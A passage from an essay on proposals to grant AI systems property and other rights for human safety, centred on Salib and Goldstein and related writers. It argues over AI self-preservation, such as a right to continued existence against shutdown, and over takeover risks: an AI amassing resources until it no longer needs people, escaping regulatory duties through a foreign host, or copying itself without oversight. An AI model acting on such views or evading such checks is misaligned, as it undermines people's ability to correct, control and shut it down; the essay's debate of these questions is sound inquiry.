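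The argument is weakest on whether people would have anything left to sell. In response to a post on the discussion site LessWrong that introduced the paper and was also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader named Seth asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods.

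A party can have that advantage without being better at anything. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, but pays an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. AI systems can copy themselves, so they would not be short of time, but they might be short of chips. People do not need chips to live, so a system could save its computing power for more valuable work and pay people to look after the servers. If electricity were the scarce resource, AI systems would compete for it with humans, who need energy to live, and the argument for peace would fail.

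Cotra's later post describes a stage, which she calls supremacy, at which trade would collapse anyway. Removing people from a field would then raise its output, because dealing with them would reduce output by more than they contribute. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could end if AI becomes powerful enough. They also accept that rights could make matters worse, because a moderately powerful system might use its property to become one that no longer needed or feared people. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. Systems might have to record how they use computing power, share copies of their weights with regulators, and change their own capabilities only under human supervision.

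Settlers avoided the king's captain at Cacheu by trading elsewhere. A regulator would have the same trouble with an AI system, which might escape its duties by finding a host in another country.

The blogger Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, also wants AI systems to own property, but does not think people need to stay useful to keep theirs. Everyone who owns something has a reason not to seize other people's property, because his own might be taken next. The other American states could easily take Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, but they would do enormous damage to their own economies. Guive thinks AI systems with savings would be cautious about robbing humans for the same reason, even after human labour had become worthless.

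Guive admits that this works only if many kinds of AI systems enter the economy gradually. He contrasts the British in India, who let some royal houses keep their lands until 1948, with the British in Tasmania, who killed many of the islanders and moved the survivors to a penal colony. He expects the worst outcomes when a separate and far more powerful society arrives suddenly. The lançados came a few at a time and lived in their hosts' houses, which is the gradual mixing he hopes for. But they were the weaker side, so their history is little evidence of whether a stronger newcomer would respect its hosts' property.

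Other writers start from what AI systems may be owed. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that an AI person's rights should follow from its nature, not from what people find expedient. Salib and Goldstein would not entirely disagree, since they say they consider only human safety. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) expects continued existence to be a basic right of any AI that is a person, and tries to reconcile that right with people's ability to switch the system off. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would keep the peace by itself, because AI systems could not trust people to go on honouring it.

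Hao and Ho's results also complicate the right to exist. If a company switches off one instance but keeps the weights, whether it has ended anybody depends on what the self is, and the versions in their experiment gave different answers.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that AI systems have inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. It leaves open how the law should count individuals that can be copied, which a court would need to know to decide whether a thousand copies own one bank account or a thousand.

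Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems no right to copy themselves. A system can copy itself almost instantly, whereas people take years to raise a child, so AI systems free to reproduce without oversight could soon outnumber people many times over. They would also find it easier to act together. Under this rule, a law-abiding system would need human permission for every successor. That would give people some of the influence over the next generation that African families had over the lançados' children, but only while someone could count the copies and stop unapproved ones.
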